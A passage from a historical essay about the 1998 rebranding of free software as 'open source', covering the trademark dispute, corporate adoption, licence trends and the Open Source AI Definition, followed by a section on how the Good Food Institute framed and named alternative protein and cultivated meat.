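Perens says he wrote the guidelines without Stallman's freedoms in front of him, working mainly from the licences Debian already used, including the GPL. When he sent them to Stallman, Stallman replied that they were "a good definition of Free Software". Stallman later objected that the campaign did not mention freedom, but the two sides disagreed little about which programs qualified.

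The rules soon put pressure on Troll Tech, a Norwegian company. KDE, an early attempt at a free desktop for Linux, was built on the company's library of graphical components, Qt, whose licence prohibited modification. Many users wanted a desktop badly enough to overlook this, but others began writing a free replacement for Qt and a rival desktop, GNOME. When those projects began to succeed, Troll Tech gave in and sent Perens its new licence to check before publishing it. The definition gave critics a clear standard, but Troll Tech met it because it risked losing the Linux market.

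### A name too descriptive to own

In February 1998, Perens applied to register "Open Source" as a certification mark, a kind of trademark that its owner lets others use on products that meet a standard. A company that used the term for closed software would then risk a lawsuit. Perens filed the application through Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit he had helped found for Debian.

A dispute over who owned the mark soon followed. In March 1998 Perens sent Raymond an e-mail transferring it to him. In August Perens and two other directors resigned from Software in the Public Interest after complaints that it was too secretive, and its new board did not accept the transfer as valid. On 22 November Raymond published the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (1998), which listed owning and defending the mark as part of the organisation's mission. The Initiative's official history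 dates its founding to February, but Raymond wrote in the announcement that he and his colleagues had only just formed it. The name and the argument therefore preceded the formal organisation by about nine months.

Six days later Software in the Public Interest, the trademark's old owner, responded with *Future of the Open Source trademark* (1998), which asked free software developers to help decide who should hold the mark. It wanted an open organisation, preferably one controlled by its members, and reported that Raymond had claimed the right to decide himself. Raymond's announcement had ruled out making the Initiative a membership association for the time being, on the grounds that such bodies were too complicated to run. Within a year of dropping Stallman's label, the people promoting the new one were disputing who could speak for it. Perens resigned from the Initiative in early 1999.

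By June 1999 the application to trademark "open source" had lapsed. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (1999), Raymond called the campaign partly a victim of its own success and wrote that there was almost no chance the patent and trademark office would register the phrase, because it was too descriptive. A trademark has to identify a particular source or standard, and most people would read "open source" as a plain description of software with open code. Peterson had looked for a term that newcomers would understand at once, and such terms are difficult to trademark.

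However, the application lapsed before the office made a final decision. Russ Nelson, a member of the Initiative's board, wrote in *Serious trademark trouble* (Nelson, 2000) that the office had returned the application for reconsideration, nobody had acted on it, and it had timed out. A newsgroup post by Florian Weimer quotes the official status as "Abandoned: Applicant failed to respond to an Office action." The office might well have refused the mark even if the applicants had responded. Nelson added that most people could not have afforded to defend the mark.

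The Initiative introduced another mark, "OSI Certified", for programs whose licences it had approved. It could control that phrase but had no legal power over "open source" itself, so it advised buyers who did not see the new mark to read the vendor's licence. Raymond wrote in *The Origins of 'Open Source'* in November 2000 that the serious abuse he had feared had not yet happened, and that the term was already spreading in the press on its own by the time the application failed.

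## 1998 to 2026: what open source won, and what became of free software

Within two years of adopting the term "open source", its promoters had most of the allies they wanted. Large computer companies were selling and supporting Linux, and investors were paying extravagant prices for shares in the small firms that specialised in it. But it is much harder to show that the name attracted any of them.

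### IBM, O'Reilly and the share boom

In February 1999 IBM decided to sell computers with Linux installed and began adapting its office e-mail and document-sharing software, Lotus Domino and Notes, to run on Linux. Corel had already released a Linux version of its word processor, WordPerfect. Salon's *Name that movement* reported that the whole industry except Microsoft was betting on Linux. It added that some of these companies might only want publicity, since a Linux announcement was the easiest way to get a product into the trade press.

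Tim O'Reilly, who had convened the April 1998 summit, became one of the movement's main public figures. He hired Brian Behlendorf, a leading developer of Apache, and Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl. In February 1999 he accepted a trade magazine's award on behalf of the "collaborative software community". Some programmers resented his new role because his company sold manuals that readers could not freely copy.

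VA Linux, which had hosted the meeting where Raymond's group chose the new term, went public in December 1999, and its share price rose 700 percent in one day. In *Two Bits*, an anthropologist's history of free software, Kelty (2008) records that the company let contributors to the Linux kernel buy shares beforehand. Many programmers had worried that the internet boom was enriching people who had not written the software it ran on. Kelty thinks this worry helped Raymond's commercial argument spread.

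Netscape, the campaign's first and most important ally, had decided to publish its code before the name existed. Jamie Zawinski, a programmer there, had urged his colleagues to share the code, but he could only argue that it was an efficient way to write software. To managers, it looked like giving away the company's property. In a paper called "Netscape Source Code as Netscape Product", Frank Hecker, a sales manager, then compared the idea with Netscape's earlier decision to let people download its browser without paying, which had looked foolish at the time but had helped the company grow. Netscape's executives accepted this business case, and it evidently mattered to them. The new name could not have influenced them, because people were still saying "free software" at the time.

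Much of the software had also won its users already. Apache's lead among web servers must have taken years to build. Investors in 1999 were buying almost anything connected with the internet, so VA Linux would probably have done well whatever people called its product.

Even the press was slow to adopt the term "open source". In August 1998 Forbes, one of the magazines Raymond had set out to win over, put Stallman, Torvalds, Wall and Behlendorf on its cover under the headline "Peace, Love and Software". The article used "free software", "open source" and "freeware". Forbes had covered the movement despite its association with hippies and with Stallman.

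The name still deserves some of the credit. Salon called the tactic "astonishingly successful" after a year. Even Stallman, who has reason to deny this, grants in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that the approach "has proved effective, in its own terms" and has persuaded many businesses to use and even develop free software. He is describing the campaign's whole rhetoric, and because the name and the business case appeared together, nobody can measure their effects separately. Demand for Linux probably existed already, and the campaign made it easier for executives to join in publicly.

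Netscape gained little from releasing its browser's code. Its licence for the existing code gave Netscape alone the right to put other people's changes into closed products, a right it needed because of contracts with other companies. After programmers complained, it wrote a second licence for new contributions, which Stallman still considered flawed. Few outsiders contributed. Zawinski resigned in April 1999, a year after the release, saying that Netscape had never published the code of a usable browser. He warned against expecting to rescue a dying project with "the magic pixie dust of 'open source'". The code eventually became Firefox, which began to attract many users in 2004.

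### Perens leaves the Initiative

On 17 February 1999 Bruce Perens announced that he would keep promoting software that met the Open Source Definition, but no longer through the Open Source Initiative. He wrote that "open source" had played down the freedoms in free software, and that Linux would not exist without those freedoms. He thought the new name had unfairly overshadowed the Free Software Foundation. He had objected to the split between the two groups and had failed to reconcile them. He took all the blame for the dispute over who owned the trademark.

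In the letter's most serious and least supported charge, Perens claimed that others had already abused the certification mark in ways he found "unconscionable", but he declined to give Salon any examples. Raymond gave a narrower reason for the quarrel, saying they had disagreed about whether O'Reilly's next summit should discuss licences that did not meet the Definition. Perens also had a reputation for leaving organisations abruptly, in a manner he called "graceless". The letter is therefore poor evidence of misconduct at the Initiative, but better evidence that one of the two people who launched the name believed, within a year, that it had weakened the movement's main idea.

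Perens wanted the movement to start teaching its new followers about freedom, but they had come for reliability and low cost, so they had no particular reason to want to learn about it. Stallman observes that most supporters of open source joined after 1998 and associate the term only with practical benefits.

Perens later rejoined the Initiative as a member but left again in January 2020 because he thought it was about to approve the Cryptographic Autonomy License, which would have allowed people to use a program only if its users controlled their own encryption keys. According to Slashdot's *Open Source Initiative Co-Founder Bruce Perens Resigns*, he accepted the aim but objected that users would need a lawyer to understand the licence. He proposed that programmers limit themselves to three licences that both the Initiative and the Free Software Foundation approved. Van Lindberg, the lawyer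 who drafted the new licence, thought that some of its opponents had made up their minds from the beginning.

Raymond returned to the Initiative's mailing list in February 2020 after years away. Within days he denounced what he called "vulgar Marxism" in the organisation, and the Initiative removed him from the list for breaking its code of conduct, according to Model View Culture's *The Culture War in Open Source is On*. Stallman had resigned from the Free Software Foundation in 2019 after an outcry over his comments on the Jeffrey Epstein case, but he later returned to its board.

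### Different values and the same work

Stallman accepts that the two terms cover nearly the same programs, but he objects that the values behind them can lead people to act differently. In his example, a company releases a closed program that works very well. A "pure open source enthusiast" is surprised that anyone could write it without sharing the code, and asks for a copy. A free software activist refuses it, makes do with something else and supports a project to write a free replacement.

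The difference has sometimes shown in practice. Some devices use software whose code the owner can read and edit, but they check its digital signature and will not run a changed version. Stallman calls this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder. The Free Software Foundation wrote version 3 of the GPL partly to prohibit it, but Linux stayed on version 2, and many Android devices contain locked copies of Linux. Some open source supporters have also proposed writing open source programs that restrict how people use films and music. This makes sense to someone who values openness because it improves code, but in Stallman's view it would improve a tool for controlling users.

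He also thinks the new name is more misleading than the old one, because "open source" naturally means only that people can look at the code. The state of Kansas, for example, published a definition that required the code to be public but did not specify what people could do with it.

Kelty studied the same disputes and found that they had little effect on the work. After 1998 programmers went on sharing code, writing licences and coordinating projects as before, whichever name they used. Kelty also argues that no movement existed before 1998, only Stallman's foundation and thousands of projects whose developers called their work freeware, shareware, sourceware or other names. The argument over the name made these developers notice that they were all doing the same thing. Two rival explanations of that work then drew different people into it, which Kelty considers an advantage.

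Kelty and Stallman can both be right because they describe different things. Kelty is persuasive about how programmers work together, but his 2008 book concentrates on the years around 1998, when few practical decisions separated the camps. Stallman's examples concern decisions about what to refuse, and these became more common later. Stallman confirms much of Kelty's account. He writes that people from the two camps often work on the same projects and that he regards closed software, not open source, as the enemy. But he advises activists to avoid projects that call themselves "open", because each one helps to spread the idea of open source.

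Some evidence also suggests that the old values survived under the new name. Stallman cites a survey by Lakhani and Wolf of developers on SourceForge, a site that did not promote free software as an ethical cause. A considerable fraction said they were motivated by the belief that software should be free. The programmers at O'Reilly's summit had privately said much the same.

### A joint appeal over patents

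The two organisations could act together in legal disputes because they shared an interest in the same code. The Open Source Initiative joined Creative Commons, the Software Freedom Law Center and others in a brief in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over model-railway software. In 2008 a federal appeals court held in that case that breaking the conditions of an open source licence can infringe copyright. Both camps depended on that principle, and copyleft could hardly work without it.

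The Initiative and the Free Software Foundation first acted together in public in January 2011. Novell, a software company that distributed Linux, was selling about 880 patents and patent applications to CPTN, a consortium owned equally by Microsoft, Oracle, Apple and EMC. The Initiative had already asked the German competition authority to investigate, and the two organisations rewrote that request and sent it to the US Department of Justice, as Phipps reported at the time in *OSI And FSF in unprecedented collaboration to protect software freedom*. The two organisations pointed out that Microsoft and Oracle had both named free and open source software as a competitive threat in their latest annual reports, according to Silicon UK's *Open Source Groups Call For Novell Patents Inquiry*.

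The buyers changed the deal that April, on terms listed in the Department of Justice's *CPTN Holdings LLC and Novell Inc. Change Deal*. Microsoft would sell back the patents it had been due to receive but keep a licence to use them. EMC would give up 33 patents and applications related to virtualization, which lets one computer act as several. The buyers would take all the patents subject to version 2 of the GPL and to a licence that protects Linux, so they could not easily use the patents against programs that relied on those licences.

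The announcement does not mention the two organisations, and the American and German authorities were already working closely together, so the organisations' appeal may have changed little. The outcome still shows what the split had left intact, because the regulators protected open source competition partly through a licence that Stallman had written to defend freedom. The appeal also shows the limits of the new name, since Microsoft and Oracle were still opponents thirteen years after its adoption.

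### Where the money went

The most recent accounts of the main organisations show how little of the corporate money reached either side of the 1998 argument.

| Organisation | Period | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Software Foundation | Year to September 2024 | $1.18 million | $1.58 million |
| Open Source Initiative | 2025 | $0.67 million | $1.13 million |
| Linux Foundation | 2025 (forecast) | $311.3 million | $284.8 million |

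The Linux Foundation is an association of companies that hosts shared software projects. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports 2,126 members, among them Walmart, Coca-Cola and Lockheed Martin, and nearly 1,500 project communities. The foundation's forecast revenue was more than 450 times the Open Source Initiative's. Much of that money pays for engineering, events and training, so it doesn't measure spending on advocacy. About $8.4 million, or 3 percent of the total, went to the Linux kernel.

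Companies therefore paid generously for the software but gave very little to the organisation that defines "open source". According to the Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report*, sponsorships fell from $520,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025, and grants fell from $249,000 to $50,000. The Initiative attributed the fall partly to weaker technology sponsorship, a change of executive director and a decision to seek fewer grants. Its cash fell by more than half during the year, and it spent most of its programme budget on policy and standards, especially European rules on cybersecurity.

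The Free Software Foundation kept the old name and had a larger income than the Initiative. Siviq's *Free Software Foundation Inc*, a summary of its tax filings, gives revenue of $0.90 million in 2011, a peak of $2.63 million in 2018 and $1.18 million in 2024, when it had 13 employees. Revenue fell sharply in the year after Stallman's resignation, but 2018 and 2019 had been exceptional, and the later figures resemble those from before 2018. After inflation, the organisation has shrunk slightly over a decade.

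The Free Software Foundation gets its money mainly from individuals, who do not need a name that reassures executives. In December 2025 it announced two anonymous gifts worth about $900,000, among the largest it had ever received (Free Software Foundation, 2025). The people who kept the name "free software" had a small organisation that could survive without corporate allies but had no prospect of competing with the Linux Foundation for influence over the industry.

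### Fewer copyleft licences

Copyleft has lost ground to permissive licences, which allow closed versions. *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, estimates that permissive licences overtook copyleft ones sometime between 2014 and 2017. In one of RedMonk's samples, the permissive share reached 82 percent in 2022, then fell to 73 percent in 2025. RedMonk suspects that the fall comes from a much smaller sample, because data on published software packages do not show a similar fall.

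Other counts give quite different figures. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, found in 2015 that the permissive MIT licence covered 45 percent of its licensed projects, while the GPL and its variants covered 24 percent. A year later, Mend's *Top 10 Open Source Software Licenses of 2016 and Key Trends* put the GPL and its variants at 40 percent. Mend sells software for managing licences, and Linux Magazine's *The problem with license trends* warns that counts by business-oriented firms may be biased against copyleft, but Mend's figure for the GPL was higher than GitHub's. The disagreement shows how much the result depends on which projects are counted. Probably 80 percent or more of the projects on GitHub have no licence, so these percentages describe only a minority of projects.

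The shift from copyleft to permissive licences is fairly clear, and it has commercial causes. RedMonk reports that companies favour the permissive Apache licence partly because it includes protection against patent lawsuits. It also thinks copyleft's early lead owed something to the popularity of two copyleft programs, Linux and the database MySQL, so some decline was likely as other projects appeared.

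The change of name can explain only part of this. Copyleft licences remained the majority for at least sixteen years after 1998, and the Open Source Definition has always accepted both copyleft and permissive licences. No one ever voted to drop the demand for copyleft, but the campaign recruited a generation of programmers without passing on Stallman's advice to prefer it, so most people stopped seeing it as one of the movement's demands.

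### Companies that changed their licences

The GPL's conditions apply only when someone distributes a program, so a company that runs a program on its own servers and sells access over the internet can keep its improvements secret. This mattered little when people ran software on their own machines, but as cloud services grew, it let the largest companies earn money from other people's code without contributing anything back.

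The Affero GPL, or AGPL, closes the gap by requiring a company that offers a changed program over a network to share its changes with the users. Some companies went further and adopted "source-available" licences, which let anyone read the code but limit commercial use, often by banning services that compete with the owner. MongoDB, a database company, did this in 2018, and HashiCorp did it in 2023 with Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers. According to Model View Culture, such licences are meant to stop other companies from profiting from work they had not paid for.

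Elastic, which makes search software, and Redis, another database company, also dropped open source licences, then returned to them by offering their programs under the AGPL. RedMonk finds source-available licences too rare to measure, though it thinks they matter because important projects use them.

Nobody could have forced Elastic or Redis to return, because the Initiative never secured a trademark on "open source". Their return suggests that the label still had some value to them and that customers and programmers accepted the Initiative's definition of it. They may have had other reasons, including competition from copies of their programs. Amazon had developed the last open version of Elastic's software into OpenSearch, which is now a Linux Foundation project. To call themselves open source again, both companies chose a licence written by the Free Software Foundation, the strictest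 the free software camp had made.

### What counts as open source AI

The two camps' definitions had overlapped closely since 1998, but AI has begun to separate them. An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A developer can publish the weights without revealing the training data, and anyone can then run and modify the model. Both camps agree that users need the human-written source code of a conventional program, but it is less obvious what corresponds to source code in a model.

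The Open Source Initiative spent several years defining open source AI, with support from the Sloan Foundation and more than 100 participants from 27 countries, according to its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*. Its board approved a definition in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the code used to build the system and to give information about the training data, but not to release the data itself.

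*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, does not require developers to publish their training data. The Initiative argued that such a requirement would have limited the term to models that developers can train on open data alone, which it considered a tiny niche. It added that the original definition for software does not require full reproducibility either, and that other organisations could set stricter standards.

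Critics thought the Initiative had weakened the idea of open source so that at least some AI system would qualify. In October 2024 the Free Software Foundation announced that it was working on its own criteria, under which the training data would also have to be free. That month a contributor to a Debian mailing list discussion, *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), called it "very worrisome" that the two organizations had arrived at "radically different" definitions. Until then they had agreed so closely in practice that Debian could describe its system as both free and open source without confusion.

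A year later, Perens and Amanda Brock, who heads the British group OpenUK and once sat on the Initiative's board, still rejected the definition, according to FOSS Force (2025). The 1998 campaign had renamed free software without changing its rules, but in 2024 the Initiative loosened what users could expect under the name "open source." The Initiative would answer that weights and a proper description of the data are enough for people to study and modify a model. Critics reply that nobody can fully study a model without seeing its training data.

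The Initiative does not own the term "open source", and this old weakness matters more with AI models. Any company can call a model open source when it has published only the weights, perhaps under a licence with its own restrictions. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open source models from certain duties, so companies have a legal as well as a commercial reason to claim the label. In 2025 the Initiative helped members of the European Parliament challenge what it calls "openwashing", or presenting closed systems as open.

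In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative set out its position in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), which frames the question around Stallman's "four software freedoms". The business case of 1998 is of little use against a company that publishes only its model's weights, because its customers already get a cheap, adaptable model that works. To explain what they are missing, the Initiative has to argue that people should be able to study how the model was made. In November it held the first of a series of meetings on the future of the definition, which its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) presented as a chance to shape it together.

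### Who got the freedom

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, made the fullest recent case against open source in July 2025, in *Semantic drift versus ethical drift*, an article in his newsletter, Pluralistic. Doctorow begins by conceding that the new name worked. He credits it with starting an unbroken wave of adoption, so that today hardly anyone opposes open source, and even Microsoft does not.

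He takes much of his complaint about what happened next from a 2018 talk by the researcher Benjamin Mako Hill. At first all open source code was also free software, so it didn't matter that the two terms stood for different values. But each new technology then required a decision. People who cared about openness asked whether it would produce better code, while people who cared about freedom asked whether it would make anyone freer. The first group had more influence over which projects, licences and uses the community accepted.

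In Doctorow's account, a few very large companies ended up with software freedom and everyone else with open source. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook run their cloud services on freely licensed code that anyone can download, read and improve. But only the company decides which version runs on its servers and how. Because most of the programs people depend on now rely on those servers, a user can have every legal right to the code without having any control over the service.

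Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that open source freed software developers but not computer users, and that people who publish AI weights must decide whom they mean to free. *Open Source Power*, a short commentary, argues that open source has moved wealth and power from volunteers to large companies. It favours charging those companies and letting programmers refuse uses they object to, such as immigration enforcement.

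Doctorow sympathises with such restrictions but expects them to fail. He asks whether a licence that forbids military use would make Ford a military user because the Pentagon buys its cars. Creative Commons, which publishes licences for writing and art, needed a 255-page study of what "noncommercial" means, and people still disagree about it. A program may also have thousands of authors, and for more than a century any of them, or their heirs, could sue over a different reading of the rule. Freedom 0 and the Open Source Definition avoid these problems by allowing every use, including uses that a program's authors find repugnant.

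The reply to Doctorow is that wide adoption spread free code much further than principle had. Stallman's movement spent fifteen years making the moral case, and Perens recalled that by 1998 Netscape was the only business taking it seriously. The Linux Foundation now says more than 21,000 organisations have contributed to its projects. Linux, the largest success of the open source campaign, is still under the GPL, so companies' work on it has gone into a program that users may legally study, change and share.

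Doctorow accepts part of this, calling "free software" a tactical error because a deliberately puzzling name puts off more people than it attracts. He thinks people who came for better code could be recruited to the cause of freedom, and that the two camps form a useful coalition. But he regrets that those who value openness only for its results became the "senior partners" and have directed the coalition ever since.

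He also blames the name for users' loss of control in the cloud, which it probably did not cause. The GPL never required companies to share changes to programs they run on their own servers, so Google could have built the same services even if everyone had kept saying "free software". Users lost control mainly because their software moved onto other people's computers. A better argument for his side is that few people used the AGPL, which does require companies to share such changes with the users of those services. It covered only about 1 percent of licensed projects on GitHub in 2015, eight years after the Free Software Foundation published the current version. A movement that still put users' freedom first would have had more reason to promote it.

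## 2016 to 2026: alternative protein keeps its distance from animal-rights activism

Stallman spent years arguing against the people who had dropped his movement's name. Mercy For Animals, an American group that campaigns against factory farming, instead helped start an organisation that would leave out the group's moral argument. In 2016 it set aside $540,000 for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternative protein, meaning substitutes for meat, eggs and dairy made from plants, by fermentation or by growing animal cells. Meat grown from cells is now usually called cultivated meat. By 2026 the institute had about 250 staff on several continents, and eight American states had restricted the sale of cultivated meat.

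### A PETA campaigner turns to food technology

The institute's founder, Bruce Friedrich, had been a vice president of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), the best-known American animal-rights group. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Alternative Meat Need Philanthropy to Take It Beyond?* (2023), he ran campaigns there in the late 1990s and 2000s, such as "McCruelty" and "Murder King", that drew attention to the animals used for fast food. He came to doubt that they had changed what many people ate. By then Impossible Foods and Beyond Meat were trying to make plants taste like beef, and he thought such products might change people's diets when persuasion had not.

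In 2016 Friedrich explained the plan to Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Mercy For Animals' leaders had the idea and first considered a division of their own group, then settled on a separate charity whose mission also covered sustainability, climate change and global health. A separate charity could approach a meat processor without a record of campaigning against it, even if its founder had one, though Friedrich did not say that food companies would have shunned a branch of Mercy For Animals.

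The institute described its method as "taking ethics off the table". Most people choose food by taste, price and convenience, so a substitute that matched meat on all three would sell to shoppers who never thought about animals. But Friedrich and his colleague told the evaluators that they hoped to eliminate as much animal suffering as possible, by reaching people whom moral arguments would never have persuaded.

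Their favourite precedent was plant-based milk, which grew from a tiny fraction of 1 percent of American milk sales in 1990 to roughly 10 percent in 2016. The institute credited better products and marketing for this, not ethics or education. In 2018 it calculated that the same success for plant-based meat would mean 1.2 billion fewer animals slaughtered a year. Plant-based milk sales then equalled 13 percent of dairy milk sales, while plant-based meat had about 0.3 percent of the meat market. The institute multiplied the difference, 12.7 percentage points, by the 9.46 billion animals that Americans slaughtered in 2017.

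The calculation assumes that every plant-based burger replaces a beef burger. At a 2019 conference, the founder of a cultivated-pork company cited a study by the supermarket chain Kroger that found 93 percent of customers who bought Beyond Meat also bought animal protein. Some of them were presumably eating less meat, but the figure doesn't show how much less.

### Animals move down the list

The Good Food Institute's reasons changed gradually, as its published plans show. At first it wanted a "healthy, humane, and sustainable food supply". Its *Strategic Plan v.4* (2018) named four problems with industrial animal farming: environmental damage, food insecurity, risks to human health and the treatment of animals. Animals came last, but the plan still described "thinking, feeling animals" who suffered "painful mutilations", and the institute still wanted to remove animals from industrial systems.

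By the end of 2019, the Good Food Institute's mission no longer included the word "humane". *GFI's Blueprint for Impact in 2020* (2019) aimed to create a "sustainable, healthy, and just food system", and mentioned humane production only in a sentence about the world the institute hoped to see. *Blueprint v.10* (2024) begins with the problems of animal farming (land, feed crops, greenhouse gases, antibiotic resistance and the risk of pandemics) but does not include animal suffering among them. It compares alternative protein with electric cars, which cut pollution without anybody having to drive less. The institute still mentions animals in a phrase it often repeats, that it wants a food system better for "the planet, people, and animals". *Policy Plan 2025* (2025) goes on from the same phrase to climate, global health, food security and biodiversity.

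Friedrich has since added national interest to the case for alternative protein. In Food Technology's *Making the Case for Alt-Meat*, a 2026 interview about his book *Meat*, he argued that food security is national security. He said China wants to import less food, Israel, Singapore, Korea and Japan depend heavily on imports, and the United States and Brazil want to keep their lead in agriculture. He chose not to write an anti-meat book because he thought a worldwide change in meat production needs support from both left and right, which would vanish if advocates called some foods more virtuous than others. He also thought that asking people to change their diets had failed.

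The new reasons may have led to a smaller goal. In 2018 the institute wanted to end the industrial use of animals. In 2024 it presented alternative protein as a way to meet rising demand for meat within planetary limits. The world could do that and still slaughter as many animals as it does now. Andy Jarvis of the Bezos Earth Fund, a climate funder, told the Chronicle that he hoped alternative protein would take 10 percent of the meat market within a decade. Because demand for animal products was growing faster than that, he said, success would mean "just standing still". An environmental funder might accept this result as a large saving in emissions, but it would be much worse for Mercy For Animals.

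### One institute, several descriptions

Animal-welfare donors went on paying for much of the work. In 2018 Animal Charity Evaluators was considering a statement that the Good Food Institute, unlike charities that drew on the animal movement, sought donors interested mainly in the environment, food or health. When asked for details, the institute replied that its money had come primarily from donors who put animal protection first (*Follow-Up Questions for The Good Food Institute, Part Two*, 2018). Two foundations concerned with the environment were together giving $500,000 a year. The institute had recently hired three fundraisers to find more such donors, and was moving its records to a system that could track which causes each donor cared about and supply suitable material.

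The institute described its work differently to different readers. For the evaluators, it estimated how many billions of animals it could save and discussed how to "accelerate the demise of animal agriculture". In *Alternative proteins*, Specht, its vice president for science, presented such proteins to scientists at the National Academies as a solution for climate change, food security and global health. In *Principles for Labeling Cultivated Meat*, Cohen (2024) introduced the institute to a Department of Agriculture audience as working for a sustainable, healthy and just food system.

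None of this was secret. Animal Charity Evaluators published the institute's answers on its website, and Friedrich tells interviewers that he is a vegan and once worked for PETA. Each description was also true. A legislator who discovered the animal-welfare donors could still have felt misled about which reason mattered most. The institute could reply that it had listed animals among its reasons from the beginning, and that funders who cared only about the climate and funders who cared only about chickens were supporting the same laboratories.

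Revenue grew from about $2.9 million in 2016 to almost $43 million in 2021. Foundations gave about 26 percent of it, and individuals who donated $25,000 or more a year gave about 61 percent. By 2023, Open Philanthropy, a grant maker associated with effective altruism and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had disclosed more than $17 million in grants for alternatives to animal products. The grants came from its farm-animal welfare programme and made up about 14 percent of that programme's giving.

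### Why "clean meat" lasted three years

According to Faunalytics' *What's In A Name?*, people first called meat grown from cells "in vitro" or "lab" meat, and then "cultured" meat. "Cultured" was the researchers' usual word when the Dutch scientist Mark Post cooked the first such burger in 2013. Friedrich's scientific staff reported that food scientists at a trade conference took the word to mean salted, cured or aged.

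In 2016 the institute began promoting the name "clean meat" instead, to evoke clean energy and the absence of bacteria and drug residues. Its survey had found that 20 to 25 percent more people accepted the product under that name than as "cultured meat". Critics objected within days. KQED's *The Clean and Dirty of Lab-Grown Meat* quoted Nicolette Hahn Niman, a rancher and author, who said that good farming depends on dirt. Emily Moose, whose organisation runs welfare labels for meat, objected to the implication that all other meat was dirty.

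The Good Food Institute could ignore ranchers, but it wanted meat companies as partners. In *How we talk about meat grown without animals* (2018), it conceded that the word "clean" put these companies on the defensive and that it needed their support to get through regulation. The chief executives of several start-ups had already met and chosen a replacement, "cell-based meat", which was the term then used by Memphis Meats, a leading company since renamed Upside Foods.

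That year the institute collected more than 70 alternative names, narrowed them to 31 and then to five, and tested those five on over 1,000 American consumers. "Cell-based", the industry's choice, was the least appealing and ranked last for making people want to try or buy the product. "Slaughter-free" did well on every measure, but the institute suspected, with reason, that meat producers would like it no better than "clean", since it reminds people that conventional meat comes from slaughter. The institute decided to keep saying "clean meat" to the public and to use "cultured" or "cell-based" wherever "clean" might do harm.

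That arrangement lasted about a year. In September 2019 the institute and Upside published a study by the food consultancy Mattson that favoured "cultivated meat". According to New Hope Network, the institute had required a neutral, appealing and easily understood name that would let the existing meat industry join the conversation. People in Mattson's focus groups associated "cultivated" with farming and care. World Animal Protection's *What's in a name?*, a report from the institute's conference that month, said the start-ups generally agreed that any name had to respect the existing industry. Josh Tetrick, whose company sold plant-based eggs and was developing cell-grown chicken, hoped people would eventually just say "meat".

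Friedrich reported in *Cultivated meat* that companies quickly followed. In 2020 the institute found that 37 percent of them used "cultivated", 25 percent "cultured" and 18 percent "cell-based". When it polled chief executives in September 2021, 75 percent of the 44 companies that replied preferred "cultivated" and only one preferred "cell-based".

| Name | Main backers | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
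| In vitro, lab-grown | Early press; later, opponents | Sounds like an experiment |
| Cultured | Researchers, some companies | Suggests a petri dish, or cured food |
| Clean | The institute, other animal advocates | Implies that other meat is dirty |
| Cell-based | Several start-ups in 2018 | Unappealing, and all meat consists of cells |
| Cultivated | The institute, and most companies by 2021 | Does little to explain how companies make it |

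Whether a name seemed neutral depended partly on the listener. At a Department of Agriculture conference, Hallman (2024), who studies public perceptions of food, attributed "cultivated", "clean" and "slaughter-free" to animal advocates, and "cell-based" and "cultured" to producers. He added that choosing a name was more than a marketing exercise, because a food's common name has to describe it accurately.

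The naming studies mostly measured what people said they would try or buy. Hardly anyone had the chance to buy the product, so the studies can't show whether any name would have increased sales.

### Meat companies, governments and climate money

Meat companies responded to the softer approach, the growing market, or both. In a progress report to donors, the Good Food Institute (2019) said that it had worked with eight of the world's largest meat companies and helped four of them develop plant-based products. Its staff presented the case for cultivated meat to more than 25 investors, including Cargill, and Memphis Meats afterwards raised $19 million. By 2019 Cargill, Tyson, Maple Leaf and Perdue were describing themselves as protein companies. Some of these allies were using vegetables to sell chicken. Perdue, for example, was spending half of its 2019 marketing budget on nuggets that mixed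 chicken with cauliflower and chickpeas.

Governments and climate funders gave larger sums, most of them to university scientists:

| Funder | Year | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of India | 2019 | $640,000 | Cultivated meat research at a national laboratory |
| US National Science Foundation | 2020 | $3.55 million | University of California, Davis |
| US Department of Agriculture | 2021 | $10 million | A cellular agriculture centre at Tufts University |
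| Bezos Earth Fund | 2023 | $5.5 million | Good Food Institute |
| Bezos Earth Fund | 2024 | $30 million each | Three research centres, in the United States, Britain and Singapore |
| European Union | 2024 | about $7.6 million | A consortium working on cultivated meat and seafood |

The Bezos Earth Fund is the best evidence that the new description won an ally. Jarvis told the Chronicle that the fund saw alternative proteins "as climate tech", and a climate fund would have had little reason to pay for a campaign about slaughter. It is harder to say whether the description helped win government grants. The institute's own grants, about $21 million across 118 projects by 2024, had often paid for a scientist's first experiments, and several of those scientists then won public money. But agencies judged the science, and some had other interests. The Department of Agriculture's $243,247 grant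 for pea protein, for example, could also create a new market for American pea growers.

This funding was far less than the field said it needed. A 2021 study for the British government and the ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that public research needed $4.4 billion a year. The institute estimated that governments had spent a total of $1.67 billion on research and commercial development by the end of 2023.

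### Laws about words

Meat producers first attacked the labels. In 2018 Missouri made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to present as meat any product that did not come from harvested livestock or poultry. The institute admitted to the evaluators that it had misjudged the threat from state legislatures and been "caught off-guard". It sued Missouri together with the plant-based company Tofurky, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Animal Legal Defense Fund. In 2019 it opposed label bills in 25 states and reported success in 14.

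Success was often temporary. Texas, Nebraska and Virginia were among the 14, but by 2026 Texas and Virginia had label laws and Nebraska had gone further. Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026) counted 23 states with special label rules. Supporters usually say the laws prevent confusion, but the institute said Missouri's aim was to protect meat producers from competition.

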